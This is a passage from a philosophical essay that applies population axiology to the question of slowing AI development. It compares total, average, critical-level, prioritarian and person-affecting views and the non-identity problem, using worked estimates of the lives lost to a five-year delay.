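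McMahan compares saving a twenty-year-old, who will then live to eighty, with creating someone who will live to sixty. Each adds sixty years of good life, yet it is hard to believe that the reasons are equally strong. He concludes that the reason to benefit someone who exists is stronger than the reason to create someone with the same benefits. But enough new people could still outweigh one existing person, so he adds a moral constraint against killing. That constraint may do little for group 1, because slowing a technology down does not obviously kill those who die waiting for it. A constraint on action is also not part of an axiology.

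### The same years, divided among more people

The best-known difficulty for the total view is that it implies what Derek Parfit called the *repugnant conclusion*. However good the lives in a population are, some much larger population would be better even though each life in it was barely worth living. Ten billion people with 1,400 good years each have 14 trillion between them, so on the total view it would be better to have fifteen trillion people with the equivalent of one good year each. Some philosophers accept this conclusion. Michael Huemer argues in *In Defence of Repugnance* that several biases distort people's intuitions about it and that the alternatives have worse implications.

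Hilary Greaves's *Population axiology* surveys the main impersonal alternatives to the total view, which also differ from it on replacing group 1. In the full world, Early and Late contain the same total years of life, but Late divides them among 310 million more people, which makes no difference on the total view. Where Early has one person who lives to 1,475, Late has one who dies at 75 and another who lives for 1,400 years.

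Suppose the full world lasts 10,000 years. It then contains 100 trillion years of life, or about 71 billion lives of 1,400 years each. Perhaps 100 billion people have already been born.

The *average view* ranks outcomes by average welfare over everyone who ever lives. Late has the same total as Early and more people, so its average is lower. If *N* people ever live in Early and replacement adds *n*, the share of the average that the delay loses is

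*n* / (*N* + *n*),

or about 0.18 per cent. *N* includes the dead, so the price of delaying AI depends partly on how many people lived in the Stone Age.

On the average view, by contrast, a delay in settling space matters little, because the number of people who live there makes no difference if they are equally well off. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, say that on this view it matters relatively little whether humanity continues and expands. They add that more generations at today's standard of living would still raise the average, since most people in the past were worse off.

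The average view's main difficulty is what Greaves calls the *sadistic conclusion*. Adding many people with good but below-average lives can lower the average more than adding a few people whose lives are worse than nothing, so on this view it is sometimes better to add the miserable people.

On a *critical-level view*, a life adds value only if its welfare is above some threshold, α. The value of an outcome is the sum of (*w* − α), where *w* is each person's lifetime welfare. Late has *n* more people for the same total welfare, so it loses

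*n* × α.

With a threshold of fifty good years, that comes to 15.5 billion years, so the newcomers make up for about 96 per cent of what group 1 forfeits. The threshold matters even more for space settlement. If future people lived for a century and the threshold were 120 good years, each of them would make the outcome worse, so delaying settlement would be an astronomical gain rather than the astronomical loss Bostrom describes.

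A high threshold also leads to the sadistic conclusion, that adding a person with a bad life can be better than adding people with good ones. With the threshold at fifty good years, adding one person with a welfare of −10 lowers the total by 60, while adding two people with a welfare of 10 each lowers it by 80. A low threshold makes this problem less severe but allows a vast population of lives just above the threshold to count as better than any number of excellent lives.

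*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2020) shows that when a choice leaves a large enough population unaffected, the average view and many others agree in practice with some view that adds up the value of lives. The average view then works like a critical-level view, because adding a person raises the overall average only if that person's welfare is above the average of the unaffected population. The hundred billion humans who lived in the past are far too few to have this effect compared with the future population Bostrom describes. But if animals or people on other planets count, the unaffected population might be large enough that even an average utilitarian would care how many people settle space.

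*Variable-value views* are a compromise. They treat extra people as valuable when there are few and as nearly worthless when there are many. Greaves gives the general form as average welfare multiplied by a function of population size that rises ever more slowly towards a ceiling. One such function is *N*/(*N* + *K*), which reaches half its ceiling when the population is *K*. The value of an outcome is then total welfare divided by (*N* + *K*), and replacing group 1 loses a share of

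*n* / (*N* + *K* + *n*).

If *K* is one trillion, that is about 0.026 per cent. These views avoid the repugnant conclusion because extra lives can add only a limited amount of value, but for large populations they resemble the average view and share its sadistic conclusion.

A *prioritarian view* counts a gain for more if it goes to someone who is worse off. Applied to whole lives, it might add up the square roots of people's lifetime welfare. One more good year for someone who would otherwise die at 75 then counts more than four times as much as one for someone who will live to 1,475. The members of group 1 have short lives by the standards of their contemporaries, so a prioritarian might be expected to mind their deaths most. If nobody replaces them, their loss does count heavily. But if newcomers take their places, the prioritarian sum is *higher* in Late:

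√75 + √1,400 ≈ 46.1, whereas √1,475 ≈ 38.4.

The same thing happens with any formula that gives no value to an empty life and less weight to each additional year. Such a formula favours spreading good years over as many people as possible, and replacing people who die is one way to spread them. It also makes the repugnant conclusion easier to reach. About 375 billion lives of one good year would outweigh ten billion lives of 1,400 years, while the total view would require more than 14 trillion such one-year lives. A prioritarian can avoid preferring Late by adding a critical level of at least 59 good years in this example.

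Every view found so far has some such difficulty. Greaves describes several proofs, each showing that no axiology can meet all the requirements on a certain short list, even though each requirement seems hard to deny. Every list rules out the repugnant conclusion or something close to it, so accepting that conclusion is one way to avoid all of these impossibility results.

### Counting later welfare for less

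An axiology can also be impersonal and still favour the near future. With *pure time discounting*, welfare counts for less simply because it comes later. If the discount rate is ρ, a good that arrives in *t* years counts for e^(−ρ*t*) of what it would count for now. A benefit that flows at a steady rate for a very long time loses a share of

1 − e^(−ρ*d*)

if it starts *d* years late. At 1 per cent a year, a five-year delay loses 4.9 per cent. Unlike *d*/*T*, this share does not depend on the length of the future, so a civilisation that lasts a billion years loses the same 4.9 per cent as one that lasts a thousand.

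Discounting also makes group 1's loss a larger share of the future's total value. At a rate of 1 per cent, 1,400 expected years of life count for only about 93, so the group loses the equivalent of 29 billion years instead of 434 billion. But the full world's future shrinks by a much larger factor, to the equivalent of one trillion years. If nobody replaces group 1, the loss is 2.9 per cent of that total.

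Ord finds that the usual reasons for discounting don't apply to welfare itself. A later sum of money is worth less than an earlier one because people can invest the earlier sum, and because later recipients may be richer and get less out of it. People may be impatient for their own rewards, but in experiments they are roughly indifferent to when a benefit reaches someone else. Ord would account for the risk that humanity dies out first by giving each possible future a probability, which lets the risk rise or fall over time. Pure discounting is a claim about value, and its implications are hard to accept. At 1 per cent a year, preventing one death today would be better than preventing 20,000 similar deaths in a thousand years.

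### When a delay is cheap

The table gives the share of value lost through group 1's deaths in the world of ten billion places, if that world lasts 10,000 years. It leaves out the five-year wait for better health and any settlement of space. For the average and variable-value views, the loss is divided by the value of all human history, counting each past life as thirty good years. For the other views, it is divided by the value of the 10,000 years.

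| View | Value of an outcome | Newcomers take the places | The places stay empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | sum of *w* | 0 | 0.43% |
| Average | sum of *w*, divided by *N* | 0.18% | 0.42% |
| Critical-level, α = 50 | sum of (*w* − α) | 0.016% | 0.45% |
| Variable-value, *K* = 1 trillion | sum of *w*, divided by (*N* + *K*) | 0.026% | 0.42% |
| Prioritarian, square root | sum of √*w* | a gain of 0.09% | 0.35% |
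| Total, discounted at 1% a year | sum of discounted years | 0 | 2.9% |

On an impersonal view, delay can therefore cause a noticeable loss. If the same world lasted a billion years, the 2.9 per cent loss in the table would not change, but every other loss would fall below one part in ten million. A long future makes the loss a tiny share of the whole only if later welfare counts in full. Even then, the absolute loss on the total view is 434 billion years of life, unless new people make up for those who died.

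A total utilitarian could doubt all of this on factual grounds. If humanity will probably last only another 10,000 years, and people have so few children that those who die are not replaced, a five-year delay loses about 0.4 per cent of all future value, not counting the loss from waiting longer for better health. This figure gives no extra weight to people for already being alive.

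## Person-affecting views and whom each one counts

Person-affecting views start from the idea that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. Late is plainly worse than Early for a woman who dies in 2037. It is harder to say whether Late is also worse for someone who never exists because of the delay, and person-affecting views differ on this.

The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up the idea in 1973: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Greaves states this neutrality as the principle that adding a person to the world, without changing anyone else's welfare, makes the world neither better nor worse. If adding a happy person did make the world better, people would presumably have some moral reason to have more children, and many find even a weak reason of that kind hard to accept.

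### What the restriction rules out

The claim that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for people can mean several things. Gustaf Arrhenius's *The Person-Affecting Restriction, Comparativism, and the Moral Status of Potential People* (2003) begins with a weak reading, on which two outcomes can differ in value only if they differ in some human good. On this reading, beautiful scenery that did nobody any good would not make the world better. A stronger reading allows only goods that belong to individuals. If two people both become happier but one gains more than the other, the new inequality cannot make the outcome worse, because neither has lost anything.

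The total view is compatible with both readings, since it counts nothing except the welfare of individuals. Arrhenius thinks that the slogan owes much of its appeal to the weak reading, so someone who finds it obvious may not have accepted anything that separates existing people from possible ones. The version that philosophers usually call the *person-affecting restriction* is stricter, and it has two parts:

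- If one outcome is better than another, it is better for at least one person. The same holds for "worse" and "equally good".
- If one outcome is better than another for someone and worse for nobody, it is better.

Harney (2023), in *The Interpersonal Comparative View of Welfare*, names Nils Holtug, Johann Frick and Ralf Bader among recent defenders of the person-affecting restriction. He adds that philosophers often credit the restriction to Narveson, who in fact held a narrow form of it.

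Late is worse than Early for everyone in groups 1 and 2, and for some of group 3. If Late is better for nobody, the restriction implies that it is the worse outcome. But group 5 exists only in Late. If those people benefit from existing, Late is better for them, and the restriction no longer determines which outcome is worse. That would require weighing their gains against group 1's losses, and the restriction provides no method for doing so.

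### Can existing be better than never existing?

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2010) stress that the implications of the person-affecting restriction differ radically depending on whether a person can be better off for having come into existence.

The standard argument that nobody can benefit from being brought into existence comes from the philosopher John Broome. Suppose existing is better for Ann than never existing. Then never existing would have been worse for her. But if she had never existed, there would have been no Ann for it to be worse for, so existing cannot be better for her.

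Those who disagree usually reject the step from "existing is better for Ann" to "never existing would have been worse for her". Ann exists, so she can compare her life with never existing and prefer her life. That comparison is true in the world where she exists, but it need not be true in a world without her. This seems a reasonable reply, though it uses "better for" in an unusual way, because in most comparisons, if tea is better for someone than coffee, coffee would have been worse for them.

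If the reply succeeds, and the benefit of existing is as large as the welfare in the life, then anyone who adds up benefits and losses will reach the same ranking as the total view while still respecting the restriction. Each of the 5 × 10²¹ lives that delay would prevent, on Bostrom's biological estimate, would be a lost benefit, provided that we may count benefits to people who never exist. The views that give a different answer from the total view combine the restriction with Broome's conclusion or with a limit on whose benefits matter.

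### Six ways of counting

*Presentism* counts only the people who are alive when someone makes the choice, so a strict presentist has to ignore a baby due next month. Bostrom takes this perspective in his 2026 paper. The people alive today are groups 1 and 2. Group 1 loses about 434 billion years of life. Group 2 has roughly 7.4 billion members, and if the treatments make each year a tenth better, they lose the equivalent of 3.7 billion years by waiting five years. Group 1 therefore bears about 99 per cent of the loss.

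*Necessitarianism* counts everyone who will exist no matter what anyone chooses, including people not yet born, so it adds group 3. In a footnote to *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom says that on a person-affecting view it does not matter in itself when someone lives. He leaves future people out of his calculation only because different choices lead to different people. He makes an exception for embryos and foetuses, since present choices can affect their later lives. If the two outcomes diverge quickly, group 3 consists mostly of children conceived in the next few years, and necessitarians and presentists will nearly agree about the delay.

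*Actualism* counts everyone who will in fact exist. That includes group 4 but not group 5 if Early happens, and the reverse if Late happens. If nobody can benefit from coming into existence, neither group has anything to lose, and actualists agree with necessitarians. If people can benefit from it, actualism becomes unstable, because group 4 would have benefited from Early if Early happened, and group 5 from Late if Late happened. A government would therefore have to know which outcome it was going to choose before it could know which was better.

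*Harm minimisation* compares each person's life with the best life that person could have had. Meacham, in *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, gives a quantitative form of a view that Melinda Roberts published in 1998, and says that the two nearly always agree. He calls the highest welfare that a person has in any available outcome their *peak*. For this purpose, an outcome in which they don't exist counts as zero. The harm an option does is the sum, over everyone who exists if someone takes that option, of

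peak welfare − actual welfare.

An option is permissible if no other option does less harm. Suppose Ann and Ben could each have a welfare of 10, or Ann could have 15 and Ben 0. The equal division does less harm because it leaves Ann 5 below the most she could have, while the unequal division leaves Ben 10 below the most he could have.

Late harms group 1 by 434 billion years and group 2 by a much smaller amount. It doesn't harm group 4, because they don't exist in Late, and it doesn't harm group 5, because a good life in Late is the best they could have had. This is a rule about what people may do and not strictly an axiology. Meacham thinks the question of which world is better is interesting only so far as it bears on what people ought to do.

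*Wide person-affecting principles*, which Derek Parfit discussed in a 2017 paper, treat causing someone to have a good life as a benefit to that person, even if never existing would not have been worse for them. On these principles, group 4 loses in Late and group 5 gains. If both groups are the same size and equally well off, the loss and the gain cancel out, leaving the losses of groups 1, 2 and 3. But if newcomers take the places of those who died, as in the world of ten billion places, a wide principle that only adds up benefits lets the newcomers' gains make up for almost all of group 1's loss, as the total view does. A wide view could avoid this by also giving weight to how much each person receives, since someone who lives 1,475 years receives more than either of two people who live 75 and 1,400 years.

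*Counterpart views* change who counts as the same person. In David Lewis's theory of possibility, "Bob could have been a plumber" means that someone sufficiently like Bob, in some other possible world, is a plumber. Lewis calls that man Bob's *counterpart*. Which likenesses matter varies with the conversation. Meacham wants moral claims to be more stable than that, so he proposes fixed rules for matching people across the outcomes of a choice:

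1. No two people share a match, and nobody has more than one match in any other outcome.
2. People who exist before the choice match someone with exactly the same history up to that moment.
3. As many people as possible have a match.
4. Among the matchings that remain, the right one makes the harm of the option as small as possible.

He then applies harm minimisation, comparing each person with their matches. The members of group 1 are their own matches, so newcomers cannot make up for their deaths. The people in groups 4 and 5 match one another. A child born in 2036 in Late waits four years for the treatments, while the matching child in Early has them from birth.

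If there are 676 million births from 2035 to 2039 in both outcomes, and one in fifty of those born in Late dies before the treatments arrive, about 13.5 million more people miss out on a long life. At 1,400 years each, that adds about 19 billion years to the harm, or 4 per cent of group 1's loss. But if enough additional people were born in Late, the children who die could be left without a match under the fourth rule, and their deaths would no longer count as harm.

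Meacham admits that someone might call the result only "person-affecting-ish", because a child conceived in a different year by different parents is not the same child in any ordinary sense. He thinks the view is interesting whatever it is called, as long as it solves the problems.

| View | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presentism | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
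| Necessitarianism | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Actualism, if nobody benefits from existing | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No loss |
| Harm minimisation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No loss |
| Wide principles | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | A gain |
| Counterpart view | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but their lives set the standard for group 5 | Yes, if worse off than their matches |

The table shows whose losses from the delay each view counts, assuming that all the lives are good. Every view counts group 1. Wide principles come closest to the total view, because they also count the good lives that the delay prevents. The counterpart view comes less close, because it can count a future person's shorter or poorer life as a loss, but not a reduction in the number of future people.

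### Miserable lives

Narveson's slogan is about creating happy people, but few would be neutral about creating someone whose life contained only suffering. The *procreation asymmetry* is the view that, other things being equal, there is a moral reason not to create a miserable life but no moral reason to create a happy one.

Arrhenius shows why person-affecting views need something like the asymmetry. A country can adopt an energy policy that slightly benefits its present inhabitants but produces waste that will make later generations miserable. Without the policy, different people will live in the future and have very good lives. If a view ignores anyone who exists in only one of the two outcomes, only the slight gain to those now alive counts, so the country should adopt the policy, which almost nobody would accept. The asymmetry avoids this conclusion because it counts the misery against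 the policy. But it still gives the wrong answer if the later lives are barely worth living instead of miserable, which is one form of the non-identity problem.

The asymmetry is hard to justify because Broome's argument also applies to misery. If existing were worse for someone than never existing, never existing would have been better for them, but there would have been nobody for it to be better for. Arrhenius concludes that we cannot use the argument to dismiss the benefits of existence while still counting the harms.

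One defence of the asymmetry is that a miserable child has a complaint against the people who created him, whereas if they create no one, nobody exists to complain about missing a happy life. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, considers the objection that this treats complaints and gratitude asymmetrically. A happy child could be grateful to exist, and defenders must explain why that doesn't count. Meacham's harm minimisation builds the asymmetry in. Someone with a welfare of −5 could have had zero by not existing, so creating them does 5 units of harm. Neither creating a happy person at the highest welfare available to them nor failing to create them does any harm. Given a choice between creating nobody and creating two people with welfares of 5 and −5, his rule therefore requires creating nobody. Some critics think both options should be permissible, and that creating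 the pair should be required if the happy person's welfare were 6.

Uncertainty makes the asymmetry more demanding. Suppose a couple's child would have a 99 per cent chance of a life worth 50 and a 1 per cent chance of a life worth −50. If the good result never counts in favour of having the child and the bad result always counts against it, nobody should have children. Meacham suggests that one might judge harm by the child's expected welfare, which here is 49, so having the child does no harm. But if a million couples had children with these prospects, about 10,000 of the children would be miserable, and a rule based only on each child's prospects would count none of this misery against having them.

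Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, tries to fit the asymmetry into a complete theory. He proposes general principles that reduce any choice under uncertainty to choices without it, and any choice affecting many people to cases with only one person. The principles are compatible with total utilitarianism when the population is fixed, and they allow many ways of extending it to choices that change the population. He then sets out several theories of the asymmetry that differ on points where reasonable people disagree, including whether creating good lives can justify harming people who exist independently of the choice. On the versions he calls *hard*, it cannot, so in the case of the delay, the happy lives of the newcomers in group 5 could not justify the losses of group 1.

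Otherwise the asymmetry makes little difference to the comparison. If one in a thousand of the people born from 2035 to 2039 had a miserable life, there would be about 676,000 such lives in either outcome. They would count against Late only if getting better medicine earlier made such lives rarer.

### Near-indifference to extinction

Suppose everyone alive in 2040 freely decides to have no children and lives happily for 1,400 years, after which humanity ends. On the total view, this could be a loss of 10³⁰ lives. Presentists, necessitarians and harm minimisers would see no loss unless the last people minded being last. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom says that on a person-affecting view human extinction is bad only because it makes past or ongoing lives worse. On that view, a catastrophe that killed everyone would still be terrible for over eight billion people, but the absence of later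 generations would not make it worse.

The asymmetry can make extinction look like an improvement. If humanity continues, most future people will probably have good lives and a few will have terrible ones. If the good lives don't count in favor of continuing but the terrible ones count against it, it seems people ought to stop having children. Meacham, who attributes this objection to Richard Sikora and Holtug, gives three replies.

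He thinks the case stirs up feelings about other things, such as the wishes of people now alive, a right to have children, and the value of a species' survival. He points out that a couple's decision not to have a child also affects who else will live and how well, so there is no reason to expect it to cause less misery than the decision to have one. He argues that uncertainty does not make having children wrong if what matters is a child's expected welfare.

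These replies work better for a couple than for a decision about humanity as a whole. Whatever one couple chooses, billions of future people will have good or bad lives, but if humanity ends, there will be no more miserable human lives. Meacham also discusses a simpler example in which a deity who will create a world full of happy people anyway can add two more people. One would be arbitrarily happy, and the other's life would be just barely not worth living. His view forbids adding them, and he doesn't find that counterintuitive.

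The counterpart view can also make creating nobody the only permissible choice. Suppose someone can create nobody, two people with welfares of 5 and 10, or two people with welfares of 6 and 9. Meacham's rules match the 5 with the 6 and the 10 with the 9. Each pair then includes someone who is one unit worse off than their counterpart in the other pair, so only creating nobody does no harm. He thinks this seems wrong because people compare the options two at a time, and his rule permits creating either pair when the only alternative is nobody. That explains the intuition, but the result is no easier to accept when the options are different futures for humanity. In almost any realistic set of futures, each will be worse than some other for some of the people in it. Leaving aside people who already exist, extinction would then be the only permissible choice.

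A person-affecting theorist can still regret extinction for other reasons. Many people care about their descendants, and about projects that will outlast them, so the end of humanity would be bad for them even if it came after their deaths. Someone could also give the person-affecting view only partial weight. But a narrow person-affecting view can't count the lives that later people would have had as a reason extinction is bad.

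### Going round in circles

Arrhenius's best-known objection uses three outcomes and three groups of people, *x*, *y* and *z*. Each group exists in only two of the outcomes. These numbers fit his description:

| Outcome | Welfare of *x* | Welfare of *y* | Welfare of *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | do not exist |
| B | do not exist | 10 | 5 |
| C | 5 | do not exist | 10 |

A view that compares outcomes in pairs, ignoring anyone who exists in only one of the two, gives a circular ranking of A, B and C. On this view, B is better than A because only *y* exist in both, and they are better off in B. C is better than B because *z* are better off in C, but A is better than C because *x* are better off in A.

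Someone who prefers outcomes in this way seems open to a *money pump*, a series of trades that each look like an improvement but together lose money. If he is on course for A, he will pay a pound to switch to B, another to switch to C, and a third to switch back to A, which leaves him where he started but three pounds poorer. Each population would have to remain only a plan until the last trade, because creating people can't be undone.

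Considering all the options together avoids the circle. In each outcome, one group is 5 below its peak (*y* in A, *z* in B and *x* in C), so harm minimisation permits all three and gives no reason to pay for a switch. For a necessitarian who considers all three, nobody counts, because nobody exists in every outcome. This breaks the circle, but only by ignoring everyone. Arrhenius offers a similar repair for a softer view, which he credits to the philosopher Julian Savulescu. It counts everyone's welfare and then subtracts something for each person who is worse off than they could have been. With the numbers above, each outcome has a total of 15 and loses the same amount for its worse-off group, so all three are equally good on this view.

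A drawback of comparing all the options at once is that adding an option can change how two others compare. If a couple can either have no child or have a child with a welfare of 5, harm minimisation permits both. If they could also give that child a welfare of 10, having the child with a welfare of 5 becomes wrong, while having no child remains permissible. Decision theorists usually reject this dependence, since an option that nobody takes should not affect the merits of the others.

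Meacham replies that anyone who wants to keep some very common judgements has to accept that whether an option is permissible can depend on what else is available. Three populations illustrate the problem: ten people with a welfare of 10 each, ten people at 10 plus ten others at 5, and twenty people at 9. Adding the ten extra people at 5 doesn't seem wrong. Twenty people at 9 seem better than ten at 10 and ten at 5. Ten people at 10 seem at least as good as twenty at 9. Meacham proves that no theory can agree with all three judgements, always leave some option permissible, and make permissibility independent of the other options available. A total utilitarian would say that he should give up one of the judgements instead, most obviously the third. Thomas also offers a way to deal with circles in what people ought to choose.

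Whether a money pump works also depends on what the victim knows. If he knows that all three outcomes will be offered, he can see that the trades would return him to A with less money, and he can refuse the first one. If each offer comes as a surprise, he might accept them all, though by the third he could notice that he is buying back something he already had.

These problems arise only from people whose existence depends on the choice. For a fixed group, such as groups 1 and 2, each person's peak is the same under every option, so the option that does the least harm is the one with the greatest total welfare for that group. Ranking options by total welfare can't produce a cycle, so a presentist who compares launching AI in 2035, 2040 or 2045 will rank the three dates consistently, as long as he makes the comparison on a single date.

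### When the count moves with the date

Whom a presentist counts depends on the date. At about 135 million births a year, roughly 1.7 billion of the nine billion people alive in 2040 will have been born after 2026. A presentist gives these people no weight today but will count them as much as anyone else in 2040.

A plan that is best for the people alive today may therefore not be best for the people alive when it is due to be carried out. Suppose people can launch AI in 2040, with a 50 per cent risk that it kills everyone, or wait until 2060, when the risk will be 36 per cent. Suppose also that a quarter of the people alive today who reach 2040 would die during the wait. Their chance of long life is 50 per cent with a launch in 2040 and 48 per cent (three-quarters of 64) with a launch in 2060, so 2040 is the better date if we count only people alive today. But almost none of the people born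 between now and 2040 would die of ordinary causes by 2060, so only a fifth of everyone alive in 2040 would die during the wait. The average chance of long life for everyone alive in 2040 is then about 51 per cent (four-fifths of 64) with a launch in 2060, so the same theory, applied in 2040 to everyone alive at that time, recommends waiting.

Bostrom observes that old and sick people should generally want an earlier launch than young and healthy people. In a footnote to the 2026 paper, he adds that if the people in charge are never very old or very sick, they may prefer to wait for decades. By then, a new cohort with its own reasons for delay may have replaced them, so the launch could be postponed repeatedly. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, but he worries more about it under a single dominant developer or an international body with broad discretion over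 timing.

Necessitarianism has much the same problem, because by 2040 those 1.7 billion people will exist regardless of what anyone chooses then. Today's presentists could try to bind their successors to a launch date, but presentism would also give the people of 2040 good reason to break that commitment.

A presentist might answer that nobody is being inconsistent, because different people are alive in 2040, and that a change of plan is no stranger than a new electorate voting out an old government. This works fairly well as a defence of presentism as an account of what each generation has reason to do for itself, but not as an axiology, because whether Early is better than Late should not depend on the year in which someone asks. The counterpart view has less of this problem, since a count made today can already include children born in the 2030s through their matches.

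## The non-identity problem applied to slowing AI

Most person-affecting views give little or no weight to groups 4 and 5, the people who would exist in only one of the two outcomes. If policy changes easily alter who is born, those groups include nearly everyone born from now on. This leads to the *non-identity problem*. A choice that changes who is born seems to leave no later person worse off, even when the people born have worse lives than others would have had. *The Non-Identity Problem*, part of Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons* (1984), gives the best-known statement of the problem.

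### Why no later person is worse off

Parfit begins with the claim that if your parents had not conceived a child within a month of when they conceived you, you would never have existed, because any later child would have grown from a different egg and sperm. If they had conceived even a few seconds earlier or later, a different sperm would almost certainly have reached the same egg. Parfit chooses a month to avoid arguing about whether that child would still have been you.

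He then points out that a large social or economic policy changes the details of people's lives. Some people marry someone else, and other couples have their children at different times. Those children have children of their own, so the share of people who owe their existence to the policy grows. After one or two centuries, he thinks, nobody living in the community would have been born if it had chosen a different policy. He asks how many of us could truly claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars.

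Suppose these later people have lives worth living, but worse ones than others would have had under the other policy. The policy isn't worse for them, because without it they would not have existed. This holds whether or not causing someone to exist can benefit that person, a question Parfit leaves open. So on the view that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone, their lower quality of life is no objection to the policy.

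Parfit's main example is a community that must either conserve or deplete its resources. Compared with conservation, depletion makes life slightly better for two centuries and then much worse for many centuries. In the version he calls Greater Depletion, the later people live about as well as people do now. In Lesser Depletion they live much better than that, but still much worse than the other people who would have existed under conservation. Parfit thinks that such a large drop in the quality of life must give the community some reason to conserve. He therefore rejects the idea that what is bad must be bad for someone, and looks for another explanation of why the community has this reason.

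The problem does not arise in a *same-people choice*, where the same people would exist whichever option is chosen. If someone leaves broken glass in a wood, and a hundred years later it wounds a child who would have existed anyway, leaving the glass there harmed that child. Depletion is a *different-people choice*, because who exists depends on which option is chosen. Parfit further divides different-people choices by whether the same number of people would exist under each option. He thinks different-people choices are much more common than most of us assume, though we can often ignore the effect on who is born because nobody can predict what difference it will make.

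### How quickly a slowdown changes who is born

The choice between Early and Late becomes a different-people choice as soon as it changes the timing of a conception. A typical ejaculation contains about 200 million sperm, and MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, say that a difference of a few milliseconds is likely to change which of them fertilises the egg. They repeat Greaves's example of one extra car on the road, which slightly speeds or slows many other journeys, including those of people who were going to conceive a child that day. Public events have larger effects. During the British miners' strike of 1974, television closed down an hour early, and Parfit says in another essay that this affected the timing of thousands of conceptions.

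INED's *All countries*, a French demographic institute's table of United Nations estimates, gives a world population of 8.3 billion and 16 births a year for every 1,000 people. That is about 133 million births a year, or one a day for every 23,000 people. A policy that slightly changed the evening of everyone in a town of 23,000 would therefore change about one future birth per day.

Small changes also spread from person to person. If the number of people affected doubled every day, a change that began with one person would reach the whole world in 33 days. If it doubled every week, the change would take about eight months. In practice, the spread would slow as fewer unaffected people remained, and some communities have little contact with others. But a slowdown in AI would affect millions of people from the start, because it would be in the news and would change people's jobs, their savings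 and the software they use.

Suppose governments agree to the slowdown tomorrow. Women are already carrying about 97 million children who will be born whichever outcome happens. After that, suppose the share of conceptions that are the same in both outcomes keeps halving over some fixed period of *h* years. With *B* births a year, the number of people conceived after the decision who still exist in both outcomes is

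*B* × *h* / ln 2.

The table adds these people to the 97 million, assuming births stay at 133 million a year. That is reasonable for the next few decades, since Statistics Times projects 130 to 140 million a year.

| Time for the unchanged share to halve | Conceived after the decision, born in both outcomes | Size of group 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 16 million | 113 million |
| One year | 192 million | 289 million |
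| Ten years | 1.9 billion | 2.0 billion |
| Twenty years | 3.8 billion | 3.9 billion |

The last two rows match Parfit's estimate, with only about one birth in a thousand unchanged after one or two centuries. But his standard is deliberately cautious. If a different sperm makes a different person, the true figure is probably nearer the top of the table. Even 3.9 billion people are a negligible share of the 10³⁰ in the biological estimate of humanity's future.

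The delay also does little harm to most of group 3. Anyone born after 2040 has the treatments from birth in both outcomes. In the one-month row, nearly everyone in group 3 would be about eight years old in 2035, an age when few people die. Even if one in a hundred of them died in the next five years, a high estimate, about 1.1 million would miss out on a long life, compared with 310 million in group 1.

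Group 3 would be much larger if developers instead paused just before deployment, as Bostrom often favours. If they worked at full speed until 2035 and then waited five years, which is longer than most of the pauses he has in mind, nearly everyone conceived before 2035 would exist in both outcomes. Group 3 would then contain about 1.2 billion people. With the same high death rate, 12 million of them would miss out on a long life, still only 4 per cent as many as in group 1.

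### Bostrom's footnote 14

In footnote 14 of *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom leaves nearly all future people out of the person-affecting calculation, because different actions typically bring different sets of people into existence and so don't change any future person's welfare. He makes an exception for fetuses and fertilised eggs, which covers the 97 million children in the estimate above. He thinks we can also do little or nothing for past people, depending on what welfare consists of. If it includes the success of projects that outlive someone, for example, we might still help the dead a little.

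The factual part of this reasoning holds up well, except for children conceived in the first months or years after the decision. But the footnote also contains a moral claim, that on a person-affecting view the effect of our actions on which people exist gives us "no general moral reasons for action". Bostrom presents this claim as part of the view he is examining and does not defend it. The claim conflicts with wide and counterpart principles, and anyone who thinks the community in Depletion has a reason to conserve for later generations also rejects it.

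### Neither delay nor haste has later victims

Suppose a girl is born in 2036 in Late and dies of malaria in 2039, a year before the treatments arrive. She belongs to group 5, and in Early her parents would have had a different child or none. If her three years were worth living, Late was not worse for her. If the restriction to particular people is strict, advocates of speed can't claim that the delay deprived her of centuries of life and add those centuries to the ones group 1 loses.

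The same reasoning prevents advocates of caution from arguing that haste would make later generations worse off. Suppose developers launch a powerful system in 2035 before they know how to control it safely. Nobody dies, but a few people use it to take permanent control of the world, and for the next thousand years everyone else lives about as well as people do today. This case closely resembles Greater Depletion, because people alive in 2035 get their treatments early, while later generations have much worse lives than the people who would have existed after a delay. After a century or two, no one living under the regime would have been born if the developers had waited.

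*Persons in Prospect* illustrates how odd such people's position would be by imagining a twenty-second century in which people travel on foot and read by candlelight because their ancestors wasted resources. They have to acknowledge that their ancestors couldn't have saved those resources *for them*, because they would never have been born if the resources had been saved. The regime's subjects would likewise have to acknowledge that a more careful launch couldn't have been for them.

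That leaves the interests of people alive now and of the few later people who exist in either case. If developers wait, some people alive now will die of age and disease before the treatments come, but if developers hurry, the system may kill everyone. Bostrom makes this comparison in his 2026 paper. Leaving out later generations does not automatically favour speed, because a healthy twenty-year-old loses little by waiting a few years and could lose centuries of life in a disaster.

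Lives not worth living are an exception. If a rushed launch could lead to a future in which many people had such lives, their misery would count against the launch under the procreation asymmetry. Delaying medical progress is much less likely to create such lives, so the exception counts somewhat more against rushing than against delay.

### When different people count the same

Many philosophers think it is a mistake to conclude that a thousand years of oppression is no objection to a rushed launch. Parfit thinks it makes no moral difference whether a bad effect makes particular people worse off or only causes different people, with lower welfare, to exist instead. He calls this the *No-Difference View* and supports it with an example of two medical programmes.

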